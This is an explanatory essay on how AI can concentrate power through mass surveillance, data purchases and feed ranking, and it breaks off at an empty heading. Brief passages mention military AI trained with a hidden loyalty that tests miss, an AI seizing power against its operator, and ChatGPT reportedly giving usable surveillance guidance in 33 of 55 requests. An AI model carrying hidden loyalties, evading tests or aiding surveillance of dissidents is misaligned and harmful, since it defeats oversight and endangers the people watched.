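# How AI can concentrate power, from mass surveillance to control over attention and defaults

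## What it means for AI to concentrate power

Power becomes concentrated when a few people make decisions that many others have to live with. Artificial intelligence (AI), a family of computer techniques for drawing inferences from data, generating text and images, and pursuing goals, can help concentrate power in this way. A government can use AI to watch a whole population and punish dissent. A company can use it to choose which news, products and opinions a billion people see. The operator of an AI system or platform is whoever controls how it behaves toward its users, whether a company, a government, or a person who directs one. Operators' decisions can affect citizens, meaning people in their role as members of a self-governing public, whether or not they use the product.

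Operators can exercise control in two broad ways. Hard control uses force, punishment or the threat of them, as when police use face recognition to find and arrest protesters. Soft control shapes what people see, think about or choose, while leaving them formally free. For example, a social network might show news of a protest to almost nobody, and the organisers may never learn why so few people came.

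Concentration of power does not prove that disaster will follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could lead to catastrophe, points out that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it would fail. It also warns that spreading powerful AI widely is not automatically safe, because somebody still has to monitor and govern how people use it.

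### Power to and power over

In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes two meanings of "power". "Power to" is the ability to do something, such as translate a letter or diagnose an illness. "Power over" is a relation in which one person can change another's life by making it better or worse, adding or removing options, or altering beliefs and desires. In Lazar's example, Alice wants Bob's corporate secrets. She can threaten to break his arm, hack his computer to make it send her his emails, or show him evidence that disclosure would benefit society. All three count as power over Bob, including the honest persuasion.

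Philosophers disagree about how the two meanings fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power*, some treat power over as a particular ability, that of imposing one's will, while others think the two ideas are too different to combine. On either view, a gain in one kind of power does not cancel a loss in the other. An AI assistant may give people expertise they could never have paid for, but they may also come to depend on a company that decides what the assistant will tell them. Lazar adds that the new abilities go mostly to people with access to the technology, who tend to be advantaged already.

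### Three levels of power

Political theorists have looked for power over others in open disputes, in the choice of what people get to dispute, and in what people want.

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), began with open behaviour. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even if every driver complies, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who turns traffic off the road it would have taken does have power. Dahl put a number on the difference:

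M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that people do something when someone tries to get them to, and p₂ is the probability that they do it when nobody tries. If the US Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes after a televised presidential appeal and a 0.1 chance without one, the president's power over that vote is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If the two probabilities are equal, the person trying has no power, even if people appear to obey.

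On this view, power is visible when one side wins a decision. AI can influence such a decision at a bail hearing, where the defendant wants release, the prosecutor wants detention, and the judge consults a risk score from a program such as Northpointe's COMPAS. If the score tips the judge toward detention, the people who designed it have helped settle an open dispute.

Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, objected that researchers who study only decisions overlook issues that never come up for a decision. They used the term "nondecision-making" for the way the powerful limit decisions to safe issues by shaping a community's values, myths and procedures. Suppose the residents of a town complain online about contaminated water, but a ranking system (software that picks which items a person sees, and in what order) places their posts where hardly anyone scrolls. The town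 council then never has to vote on the issue.

The social theorist Steven Lukes added that power may also prevent a grievance from forming, by shaping what people believe and want until they accept their situation. AI writing tools offer a modest example. Lazar cites work by Jakesch and colleagues indicating that when people write with the help of a politically opinionated language model, their own beliefs shift too. These users have no quarrel with the operator and may regard the resulting opinion as entirely their own. This level of power is the hardest to study because, from outside, agreement that somebody produced looks just like agreement that people reached by themselves.

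### Where hard control ends and soft control begins

Bachrach and Baratz used "power" more narrowly, only for cases in which one person complies because another threatens a penalty. A sentry has power over an intruder who halts because he fears the sentry's rifle. If the intruder runs on and is shot, the threat has failed and the sentry has used force instead. "Influence" changes a person's behaviour without any threat of severe loss, and "manipulation" changes it without the person realising that anyone is demanding anything.

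What Bachrach and Baratz call power and force make up hard control. Influence and manipulation fall under soft control, though Bachrach and Baratz would have objected to including manipulation, which they classed as a kind of force because a manipulated person has no real choice. The objection is fair. In the definition of soft control, "formally free" means only that nobody compels or threatens people. How much freedom they have left depends on whether they can notice the influence and get away from it.

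Removing an option doesn't fit neatly into either category. In its Horizon virtual world, Meta surrounded each avatar with a boundary of about four feet, which makes it impossible for users to grope one another's avatars, rather than forbidding groping and punishing those who did it. Many AI assistants work in a similar way when they refuse a request. The user breaks no rule and suffers no penalty, but the option is unavailable. This counts as soft control as long as the user can go elsewhere, but that freedom is mostly theoretical under lock-in, a state in which leaving a system is so hard that few people do.

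### What has given citizens leverage

Citizens have always had things that rulers needed, so they have never depended only on rulers' goodwill. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on an online forum, argues that industrial society gave ordinary people unusual leverage because it made their refusal to cooperate so damaging.

Labour is the clearest example. Industrialisation brought large numbers of workers together in cities and in firms essential to the economy, so a strike caused heavy losses. If machines did most of the valuable work, the same strike would cost the owners little.

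AI could also concentrate power less visibly, through taxes. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a study by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, governments today have a selfish reason to look after their populations, because healthy, contented people produce more, pay more tax and rebel less. A state that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies would lose much of that reason and have a strong motive to please the companies.

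AI could make votes count for less even if elections continued. Elections come every few years, so if AI changed the economy and the military much faster than that, voters would be judging decisions that could no longer be reversed. 80,000 Hours adds that misinformation and lobbying could distort the vote itself. Votes also depend on the other kinds of leverage. A president who loses an election leaves office partly because officials and soldiers would not help them stay.

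That ability to refuse may be the most important of all. Stead and Hobbs observe in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that heads of state have always needed a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom could turn against them. Company heads have similarly needed boards and executives. Lower-ranking people have had to read the intercepted letters, make the arrests and fire the guns. AI systems that reliably carried out such orders would leave fewer people able to refuse.

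These arguments are about what could happen, and some are stronger than others. The forum essay calls its account a hypothesis, grants that no single theory explains where democracy came from, and labels the military step the most speculative, since autonomous forces would still need supply chains, maintenance and organisation. The surveillance argument is stronger, because the number of watchers a state could pay once limited how many people it could watch, and software already relaxes that limit. 80,000 Hours also gives reasons why power might stay spread out. Competition could keep strong AI models in many hands, governments could redistribute the gains, AI could make it easier to gather citizens' preferences, and those who hold power now, including voters and the press, will fight to keep it. Nobody can yet say how far AI will replace human work instead of making it more productive, or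 whether a few organisations can keep the best systems to themselves, and much depends on both.

### Systems that stand between people

Power can become concentrated when people lose leverage over their rulers, but also through the systems people use to reach one another. In *Lecture I*, on how algorithms govern social life, Lazar (2024) calls these systems algorithmic intermediaries. They include social networks, search engines, online marketplaces, messaging apps and AI assistants. An intermediary carries communication between people, as a telephone line does, but it also monitors and adjusts that communication as it passes through.

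Lazar describes three effects on power. Operators gain power over users, whom they can promote, demote or exclude. Some users gain power over others, as when a site's design rewards harassment. Over time, the accumulated changes alter wider institutions such as markets, education and political debate.

Lazar uses the analogy of a river to explain what is new about the power of algorithmic intermediaries. Laws and city walls are like the banks because they constrain people from outside, and a person can still break a law and risk the penalty. An intermediary is more like the bonds between the water molecules because it is part of the relationship itself, so users can do only what its design allows. Human intermediaries such as brokers and matchmakers have long had this kind of power, but each could handle only a few relationships. Language and social norms shape everyone's relationships, but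 nobody can rewrite them at will. Algorithmic intermediaries combine the reach of a social norm with the flexibility of a broker. Lazar's example is Mark Zuckerberg, whose decision to alter Facebook's News Feed to reduce the spread of politically polarising posts affected what billions of people read.

The newest intermediaries run on language models. A language model is a mathematical model of text that developers train on an enormous body of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word. They then train it further, on examples of good answers and ratings of its own answers, until it follows instructions well enough to serve as an AI assistant. Operators can also steer it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation and users usually do not see. A system prompt might set the assistant's tone, forbid certain topics or specify which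 products to recommend. Operators can change it in minutes without retraining the model, and the change can affect the answers that every user receives. Intermediaries gain even more power if people come to do most things online through platform agents, which are AI agents that act for a user but remain under a platform company's control.

An AI system can concentrate power without being an intermediary. The bail software described above can do so, for example, although it only advises a judge and does not connect people to each other. Measuring how much power an operator has therefore requires a method that does not depend on the type of system.

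### Degree, scope and concentration

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar proposes three measures:

- **Degree** is how much is at stake: how large and how robust an effect the operator can have on a person. Deciding who goes to jail ranks far above deciding who sees which advertisement.
- **Scope** is how much of a person's life the power covers, and how many kinds of choice it touches.
- **Concentration** is how many people a single operator has power over.

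Bachrach and Baratz similarly distinguished the weight (or degree), scope and domain of power. AI can increase all three. A lender that can disable a car remotely after a missed payment has a higher degree of power than one that must send debt collectors, because the penalty becomes nearly certain. An assistant that handles a person's news, shopping and correspondence has a wider scope than a search engine consulted twice a day. With COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, the head of one company could choose among competing definitions of fairness and so affect thousands of cases. Previously, nobody could have influenced bail across several American jurisdictions without going through legislatures or courts.

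Concentration also explains why tiny effects can matter. If an electorate of 10 million is split exactly in half, and an operator wins over 0.5 per cent of all voters from one side to the other, 50,000 people switch and the side they join wins by 100,000 votes. This assumes that the influence reaches the whole electorate, that it lasts until polling day, and that no rival pushes the other way.

The three measures do not add up to a single score. Dahl described this problem in 1957, when he compared his own power with that of the New Haven police. He could get ten students to come to an examination almost without fail, while the police could stop about half of the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He concluded that any answer about who had more power would be arbitrary. There is likewise no formula for ranking the different worries raised by a system that decides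 asylum claims for a few thousand people and one that nudges what a billion people read.

### How researchers measure influence

Dahl's formula compares what people do when someone tries to influence them with what the same people would have done otherwise, but nobody can observe both. Researchers can get around this with a randomized experiment in which, for example, a coin toss decides whether each participant talks to a slanted AI assistant or a neutral one. The two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their later opinions that is too large for luck to explain must come from the slant. Such experiments can detect some of the hidden influence that Lukes described, but they cannot show whether the new opinions run against people's interests.

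Researchers often report the result in standard deviations, which compares how far the treatment moves people with how much they already differ from one another. Suppose that support for a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, has a standard deviation of 25 points, roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. If the treated group averages 55 and the comparison group 50, the effect is 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. This unit lets researchers compare studies that use different scales. It doesn't show how long the change lasts, or whether the average comes from a large effect on a few people and none on the rest.

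### Soft control, coups and AI takeover

Writers on AI risk often discuss soft control alongside two more dramatic dangers, one of which is a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that automated militaries could make coups more likely, because insiders or hackers might gain command of the systems. 80,000 Hours describes several ways this could happen, including developers training military AI to obey an official instead of the law, or building in a secret loyalty that later tests fail to find. A coup is a form of hard control that breaks the law at a recognisable moment, while soft control may be legal and has no such moment, so it is easier to reverse at first but also easier to overlook.

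The other danger is that an AI system seizes power for itself, against its operator's wishes. Soft control does not require this and can succeed when the technology does exactly what its operator intends. Lazar does hold that language models already exercise some power of their own, because they interpret vague instructions in ways their makers cannot fully foresee. This claim concerns who makes the small decisions and does not imply that the models have ambitions.

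The dangers can still reinforce one another. 80,000 Hours doubts that interference with what people know would produce extreme concentration by itself, but thinks it could stop them from noticing a power grab or organising against it. Stead and Hobbs call concentration "extreme" only when AI lets a small group severely disempower most people in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or undo. A change to a feed that a company makes in March and reverses in April, after complaints, falls well short of that. A feed change comes closer if users have nowhere else to go, if the regulator relies on the company's own data, or if people lose influence through what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which AI slowly replaces human participation without anyone seizing power.

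## How mass surveillance turns data into control over people

Hard control depends on knowing whom to punish. A government that wants to break up a protest movement, for example, has to learn who belongs to it and where to find them. Mass surveillance is the monitoring of all or much of a population, rather than of particular suspects. To turn monitoring into control, an operator has to collect data, link each person's records, analyse them, select people and act, for example by sending an officer to someone's door.

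*AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes a case that was almost entirely automated. Lao Duan, a Chinese citizen, was blacklisted after he lost his job and could not repay a series of loans. When he visited Beijing, the city's surveillance system recognised his face at a major intersection, without a police officer having to notice him. A large electronic billboard nearby then showed his face, name and citizen ID number, with a message that he was untrustworthy.

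### The surveillance chain

Phones collect much of the data without any government request. Google's Location History service, which more than 500 million people switched on, logged a phone's position about every two minutes. It was accurate to within 20 metres and could identify which floor of a building the phone was on, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). China has more than 600 million cameras, according to Schneier on Security, and they also capture people who leave their phones at home. AI matters at this step mainly because it gives operators a reason to keep material that nobody would have had time to watch or read. Collection fails when people pay cash, talk in person, or use messaging apps that encrypt text so that only the sender and recipient can read it.

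A camera records a face, a phone company has a number, and an advertising firm has a code for a device. These records are of little use until someone links them to the same name. Face recognition software helps by turning each image into a list of numbers and looking for a stored face whose numbers are close enough. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, cites a 2018 contract with a police department in Heilongjiang Province for a system covering at least 30 million people.

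Whoever runs a recognition system chooses how similar two images must be to count as a match. If the threshold is too loose, the system confuses strangers with one another, and if it is too strict, the system fails to recognise the same person in bad light. After a wrong match, every later step targets the wrong person. Linking records also fails when government offices don't share their data. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) find that Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy that does the work. They describe AI platforms as a workaround that may create new vulnerabilities.

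Analysis turns a person's records into conclusions about where they sleep, whom they meet or what they think of the government. Language models make the biggest difference at this stage. Older software could search messages for a name or a banned phrase, so a careful dissident could avoid using them. A language model can pick up an allusion or a joke and piece together a pattern from thousands of messages. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, an essay on US surveillance law by anonymous contributors, gives the example of a "presumed loyalty" score for every citizen.

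Such a score may seem more reliable than it is. Nobody can check it against a person's true loyalty, and a model trained on past arrests learns patterns in whom the police arrested. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that manufacturers at a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026 showed cameras that they said could measure suspects' vital signs and even their core motivation. A camera can plausibly detect a pulse, but the claim about motivation comes from the companies selling the cameras.

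The operator then has to decide whom to pursue. In Xinjiang, the Chinese government's Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data from cameras, Wi-Fi and police checkpoints and flags "risky" people before they have done anything, according to Barez, Friend and colleagues in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) calls this anticipatory repression. It adds that AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices and makes them cheaper, but did not originate them. An operator is most likely to pick the wrong people when the ones it wants are rare, because even a tiny error rate then produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

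Acting on the results of surveillance still takes people, at least where it involves force. Software can issue a fine or put a face on a billboard, but a police force that can visit only 500 people can make little use of a list of 100,000 names. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) report in *The party's AI*, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, that Beijing is also pushing courts to use AI to draft paperwork and recommend judgements and sentences. They warn that this could make it harder for defence lawyers to appeal. If so, someone could go to prison because of a mistaken face match.

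Designing a system like this used to take specialists. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave usable guidance for 33 of 55 direct requests for help with surveillance. Such requests can look like routine engineering, for example when someone wants a design for running face recognition on 500 camera feeds at once. The operator still needs the cameras, the stored faces and the power to use them, but the advice makes the work easier for a small police force or a private company.

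### The price of reading everything

A government that wanted to read a billion messages a day would need 125,000 analysts, if each read 1,000 messages an hour for eight hours. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to $20 million a day.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and AI companies usually charge by the million tokens. At 100 tokens a message, a billion messages come to 100 billion tokens, so the daily cost in dollars is:

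cost = 100,000 × price per million tokens

Prices differ greatly between models and change often, so it is more useful to look at a range.

| Price per million tokens | Cost per day | Share of the human cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $10,000 | 0.05% |
| $1 | $100,000 | 0.5% |
| $10 | $1 million | 5% |
| $200 | $20 million | 100% |

The conclusion barely depends on the exact price, since human readers become competitive only at $200 per million tokens. It depends more on how much reasoning the model does. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning about every message, at $10 per million tokens, would add $10 million a day. An operator could cut that to about $100,000 a day by having a cheap model select one message in a hundred for a more expensive model to study. These figures exclude the cost of obtaining the messages, storing them and checking the results.

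Astral Codex Ten argues that scale and cost used to be the strongest deterrent to searching Americans' data in bulk. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) make a similar point about China in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*. A law that took effect there in the summer of 2026 forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. No government could hire enough people to listen in on every family, and they argue that only AI can realistically do this work. This is a forecast about enforcement, and AI monitoring would still require microphones in people's homes.

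Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 Chinese job advertisements for online censors and found that companies still rely on people for cultural and political judgement that censorship software lacks. The researchers expect companies to rely on people less over time.

### Why almost everyone flagged can be innocent

Cheap analysis makes it possible to screen everyone, which creates a statistical problem. Suppose that 1,000 people in a country of 100 million are planning violence. A system finds 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

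- plotters flagged: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
- innocent people flagged: 99,999,000 × 0.001 = 99,999
- share of flags that are right: 990 ÷ 100,989, or about 1 per cent

There are about 100,000 innocent people for every plotter, so the system flags far more innocent people than plotters, even though it catches nearly all the plotters and wrongly flags only a tiny fraction of the innocent. Honest police would have to investigate about 100 people for each plotter they found, and they could not justify arresting any of them on the flag alone. For half the flags to be right, the system would have to wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000. A second test would help if it made different mistakes. But if both tests use the same phone records and the first wrongly flags a nurse because night shifts resemble secret meetings, the second probably will too.

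Honest police need to know how likely a flagged person is to be guilty, which is 1 per cent. A ruler who wants fear cares about how much joining the opposition raises the risk of arrest, because people weigh that risk when deciding whether to join. If the 1,000 are dissidents and the police arrest everyone the system flags, a dissident has a 99 per cent chance of arrest and anyone else has a 0.1 per cent chance. Joining makes arrest 990 times as likely, even though 99 per cent of those arrested are not dissidents.

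The ruler also decides who counts as "disloyal". If the label covers a million people instead of 1,000, the same system flags 990,000 of them and 99,000 others, so about 91 per cent of its flags are right. Mass screening therefore works better for suppressing a common opinion than for catching rare criminals.

Errors still hurt a ruler, because each wrongful arrest takes up officers' time and may turn a family against the government. If the system flagged loyal people as often as dissidents, obedience would offer no protection, so the threat of arrest would no longer give people a reason to obey.

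### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja and colleagues provide the most direct quantitative evidence that surveillance AI suppresses dissent. They could not simply compare prefectures, the units of local government they studied, by how much of the technology they had, because local governments buy it in response to unrest. Prefectures with more face recognition might therefore also have more protest, which would make the technology look useless or even counterproductive.

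Researchers combined data on 9,267 episodes of unrest in China, reported in the news from 2014 to 2020, with a database of nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They identified 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its security purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

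To find out whether the purchases worked, Beraja and colleagues turned to the weather. Storms and other conditions affect whether people take to the streets, and no police department controls them. A statistical procedure picked out the local weather patterns that best predicted unrest, especially on days with unrest elsewhere in China. The researchers then asked whether the same unrest-prone weather led to less unrest where police had already built up more AI. With everything in standard deviations, and leaving out adjustments for place, time and local wealth, their estimate was:

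unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.008 × AI − 0.23 × (weather × AI)

In prefectures with an average stock of police AI, weather that favors unrest had an effect of 0.92 on unrest. Where the stock was one standard deviation higher, the effect was 0.69, or about a quarter smaller. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect was at least 50% smaller. Cameras without AI made no detectable difference.

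Two checks support the idea that policing was responsible. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools did not weaken the effect of the weather, so a modern or well-run local government probably doesn't explain the result. A history of unrest did not weaken the effect either.

More police AI seems to have dampened surges in protest, but it made almost no difference in average weather, as the near-zero middle term of the equation shows. The estimate of 0.23 is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range from roughly zero to twice that size, though it becomes somewhat firmer when the researchers adjust for more local conditions. The amount of AI in each place was not random, and news reports miss some unrest. The data also end before police could use today's language models. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

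The same study suggests how repression can make further repression easier. In the two years after a firm won its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 per cent, including some for ordinary commercial customers. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of them worked at desks, which leaves fewer people on patrol who might refuse an order.

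### Chilling effects

Unrest could fall because police arrested the organisers, or because everyone else became too frightened to take part. Writers on surveillance call the second a "chilling effect", in which people give up lawful speech or activity because someone might be watching. The legal scholar Jon Penney's book *Chilling Effects*, which Schneier on Security draws on, traces the effect to surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority, and holds that these add to one another. A personal warning from the police, for instance, should frighten people more than a camera on a pole.

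The essay mainly argues that perfect enforcement could hinder social change. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana use went from illegal and widely condemned to legal and widely accepted, partly because people broke the rules and showed others that the predicted harm did not follow. If every breach brought an immediate penalty, the essay argues, nobody could test rules in this way. This is a strong argument against perfect enforcement but a less certain prediction, because movements have also grown under heavy surveillance and no existing system comes near to catching every breach.

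Chilling effects are hard to measure because people who keep quiet rarely leave a record of what they would have said. Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance in June 2013 gave researchers a rare chance to compare behavior before and after. In a 2016 study, Penney counted visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects and found a sudden drop after the disclosures. The drop is consistent with a chilling effect, but page counts cannot show who stopped reading or whether they changed their behavior in other ways, and other news may have affected traffic at the same time. The study also predates AI systems that can read everyone's messages, so any estimate of how much more people would hold back under such systems is an extrapolation.

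### Deployments in China and in democracies

The newest development in China is the use of language models to monitor speech that the state previously struggled to follow. Ryan and colleagues found that the government is developing, and in some cases testing, systems to monitor text, video and audio in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Commercial models handle these languages too poorly for this, so the state is paying for better ones. Much of their evidence comes from procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements, which are good evidence of what agencies want and buy but weaker evidence of how well the systems work.

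Democracies use many of the same tools, with more legal limits but often with little publicity. Barez and colleagues list secret programs that members of parliament learned about only after leaks, including SyRI, a Dutch system that scored people for risk of welfare fraud. They also cite the London police's use of live facial recognition at protests, which courts reviewed only months later. Schneier on Security reports that the US Department of Homeland Security is rapidly expanding its use of facial recognition and social media monitoring to track immigrants, journalists, legal observers and protesters.

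DHS can also buy access to data that others have collected. In August 2026 a group of civil liberties organisations wrote to two Senate committees about a multi-year agreement that gives the department and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, access to CLEAR. This commercial platform, run by Thomson Reuters, can combine personal information about millions of people. In the letter, *Close the Commercial Data Broker Loophole* (2026), published by the privacy group EPIC, the organisations ask Congress to stop agencies from buying data to avoid going through the courts.

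### Buying data that would otherwise need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, and a judge grants one only if they show probable cause and specify what they will search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court applied this rule to phone-location records, at least when police demand a week or more of them from a phone company.

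The same kind of information is for sale. A weather or fast-food app requests a phone's location, and the advertising industry ties that location to an identifying code for the device. Companies called data brokers gather these records and sell them to marketers and anyone else who will pay. The records often don't include a name, but a device that spends every night at one house and every weekday at one office is easy to connect to its owner.

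Agencies argue that they may buy any data that the public can buy. Rahbar's *Laundering Data* (2022) explains that the Fourth Amendment does not regulate transactions on the open market. *End-Running Warrants* adds that the purchases break no existing statute, and quotes a government statement that *Carpenter* does not require a warrant to buy commercial data for intelligence purposes. According to *Surveillance for Sale*, published in Criminal Legal News, an agency with the budget to buy data no longer needs probable cause to get it.

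Engadget's *Don't be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data* lists Customs and Border Protection, the Secret Service and the Internal Revenue Service among the agencies that have bought such data. On March 18, 2026, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a Senate committee that the bureau buys commercial data and that it has produced "valuable intelligence". The Washington Times (2026) noted that this reversed the position of his predecessor, Christopher Wray, who told the same committee in 2023 that, as far as he knew, the FBI was not buying Americans' location data. According to the Brennan Center (2026), a working group commissioned by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence warned that nobody in the intelligence agencies knows precisely what they have bought or how they use it.

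The Supreme Court weakened the agencies' position in June 2026 but did not settle the matter. In *Chatrie*, police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had obtained a geofence warrant, which made Google hand over data on every phone within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the crime. The Court held that this was a search, even though it covered only a short period and Okello Chatrie had let Google record his location. It reasoned that people do not give up their privacy by doing ordinary things with a phone.

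Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, think this reasoning should cover purchases too, since it makes little sense for a constitutional right to depend on whether the government paid. But the Court did not rule on purchases, and agencies have other arguments. ICE, for example, says the Fourth Amendment does not apply because it buys data tied to advertising codes instead of phone numbers. Laperruque and Ringrose call that argument spurious, but a court may take years to reject it. The warrant in *Chatrie* dates from 2019, and lower courts still have to decide whether it was lawful. People also rarely find out that an agency has bought their data, so few can challenge the purchase.

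Agencies can also get messages without buying them. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them make US companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, including those with Americans. Congress let the law lapse on June 12, 2026, but collection continues because a court approved a one-year certification in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Members of Congress are arguing over whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected communications for Americans' messages.

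AI makes the legal distinction between gathering data and examining it more important. Astral Codex Ten reports that agencies may keep Americans' communications that they pick up incidentally, as long as they search them only for particular targets. When they buy data, they may usually analyse all of it. That freedom mattered less when analysis required large numbers of clerks. It became one of the issues in the AI company Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026.

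### Legitimate uses and the reach of safeguards

Surveillance also solves crimes that would otherwise go unsolved. In *Chatrie*, the police had learned little more from witnesses and security footage than that the robber seemed to be talking on a phone, until they used a warrant to get three names from Google's data. The number of such warrants rose from 982 in 2018 to more than 11,000 in 2020, although the Court noted some uncertainty about how often they work. Senator Tom Cotton defends data purchases on similar grounds, arguing in remarks reported by Lawfare that if anyone else can buy the data, the FBI should be able to use it to find a child molester or a cartel leader.

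Broader claims for public safety are harder to assess. Ji Jing's *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8 per cent in 2025 and describes AI as a main reason the country is becoming safer. A national total for one year cannot show that AI was a main cause. A useful test would compare similar cities that adopted the technology at different times, as Beraja and colleagues did for unrest, and would count wrongful arrests as well as crimes.

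The best legitimate uses of surveillance start from a known crime and a small group of possible suspects. If 200 phones were near a bank and one belonged to the robber, a test that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people would probably flag no one innocent. Using the same test on a country of 100 million would flag about 100,000 innocent people. A warrant requirement pushes police toward narrow searches, because they have to tell a judge what they are looking for and why. The requirement is much less effective if an agency can buy the data instead, or if judges are not independent of the government.

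Engineers have proposed safeguards too. Barez and colleagues discuss three:

- **Differential privacy** adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person. A health agency could use it to publish infection rates. It is no help when the whole purpose of a system is to name individuals.
- **Certified explanations** would let a defendant or a court see which facts led to a score. They could expose a system that penalises people for their ethnicity, but only where someone has the right to demand the explanation and a judge will act on it.
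- **Tools for citizens**, such as software that scrambles faces in photographs, work without the government's permission. They may stop working when the recognition system improves, and a government can ban them.

Barez and colleagues observe that public agencies almost never turn such protections on by default. Human review is another common proposal, but a reviewer who sees 100 false alarms for every real one, as in the figures above, will struggle to stay alert. A reviewer who works for a repressive government may not want to overrule the system. Laws such as the EU's AI Act can ban some practices entirely, though the act exempts national security.

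The strongest protection is to avoid storing the data in one place. In July 2025 Google began storing Location History on users' own devices instead of its servers, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Police can still seize a suspect's phone, but they cannot get from Google a list of everyone who attended a protest. But this protects only one company's records, and Google was not required to make the change.

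## How ranking decides what people see

Records of what people read, watch and click can help police find suspects, and companies also use them to rank what to show people next. Ranking is a soft form of control, because users can still look for everything else. It doesn't require the company to make an argument, whereas persuading people with a chatbot would.

Social networks originally showed people posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Users of this chronological feed could work out why they were seeing a post. Most platforms now use a ranking system by default, which often adds posts from strangers.

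### From thousands of posts to one feed

X, formerly Twitter, is a useful example because it has published much of its code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through the version from August 2026, describes what happens when someone opens the "For You" feed:

1. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from strangers.
2. For each post, a model predicts about sixty reactions by this particular user, such as the probability of a like, a reply, a mute or a report.
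3. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results to get a score.
4. Further rules raise or lower some scores, and the system selects the top 50 posts.
5. A separate set of rules removes posts that the user should not see, and 35 posts reach the screen.
6. The user's reactions become data for later predictions.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

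Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is the weight the operator gives it. A few predictions are amounts instead, such as seconds spent looking at the post. In August 2026, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and a report −234.

Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a recipe and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. Its score is 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10. A political insult has a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 5 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.27 and ranks higher. If the operator cut the weight on replies from 5 to 0.5, the recipe would score 0.055 and the insult 0.045, so the recipe would rank higher even though the posts and the user's tastes had not changed.

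The formula multiplies the report weight, 234, by the chance that this viewer will report the post, and does not count reports from other people. Some X users misread this when they divided 234 by 0.5, the weight for a like, and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. If the chance that the viewer will report the post is one in 10,000, the post loses about 0.02 points. Reports are so rare that they would barely affect the ranking without a large weight.

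### Where an operator can intervene

An operator can change the weights at any time, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *twitter showed us its algorithm what does it tell us* notes that platforms often do. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* tracked the weight on a tap of "not interested" through X's releases. It went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December, a change few users could have detected from their own feeds.

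Boosts and demotions change a post's score in particular cases. X multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75. When two people follow each other, X raises the reply weight on their original posts from 5 to 20. These rules apply whatever a post's politics, but an operator could use the same method to multiply the score of every post that praised a favoured candidate by 1.5.

Exclusions remove a post no matter how high it scores. For example, X's code contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that keeps certain posts out of recommendations because of Brazilian electoral law. X also applies stricter rules to posts from accounts a user doesn't follow than to posts from accounts they do. So an author's followers may still see a post that the system has stopped showing to anyone else, which makes the exclusion hard for the author to notice.

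### Why the top places matter

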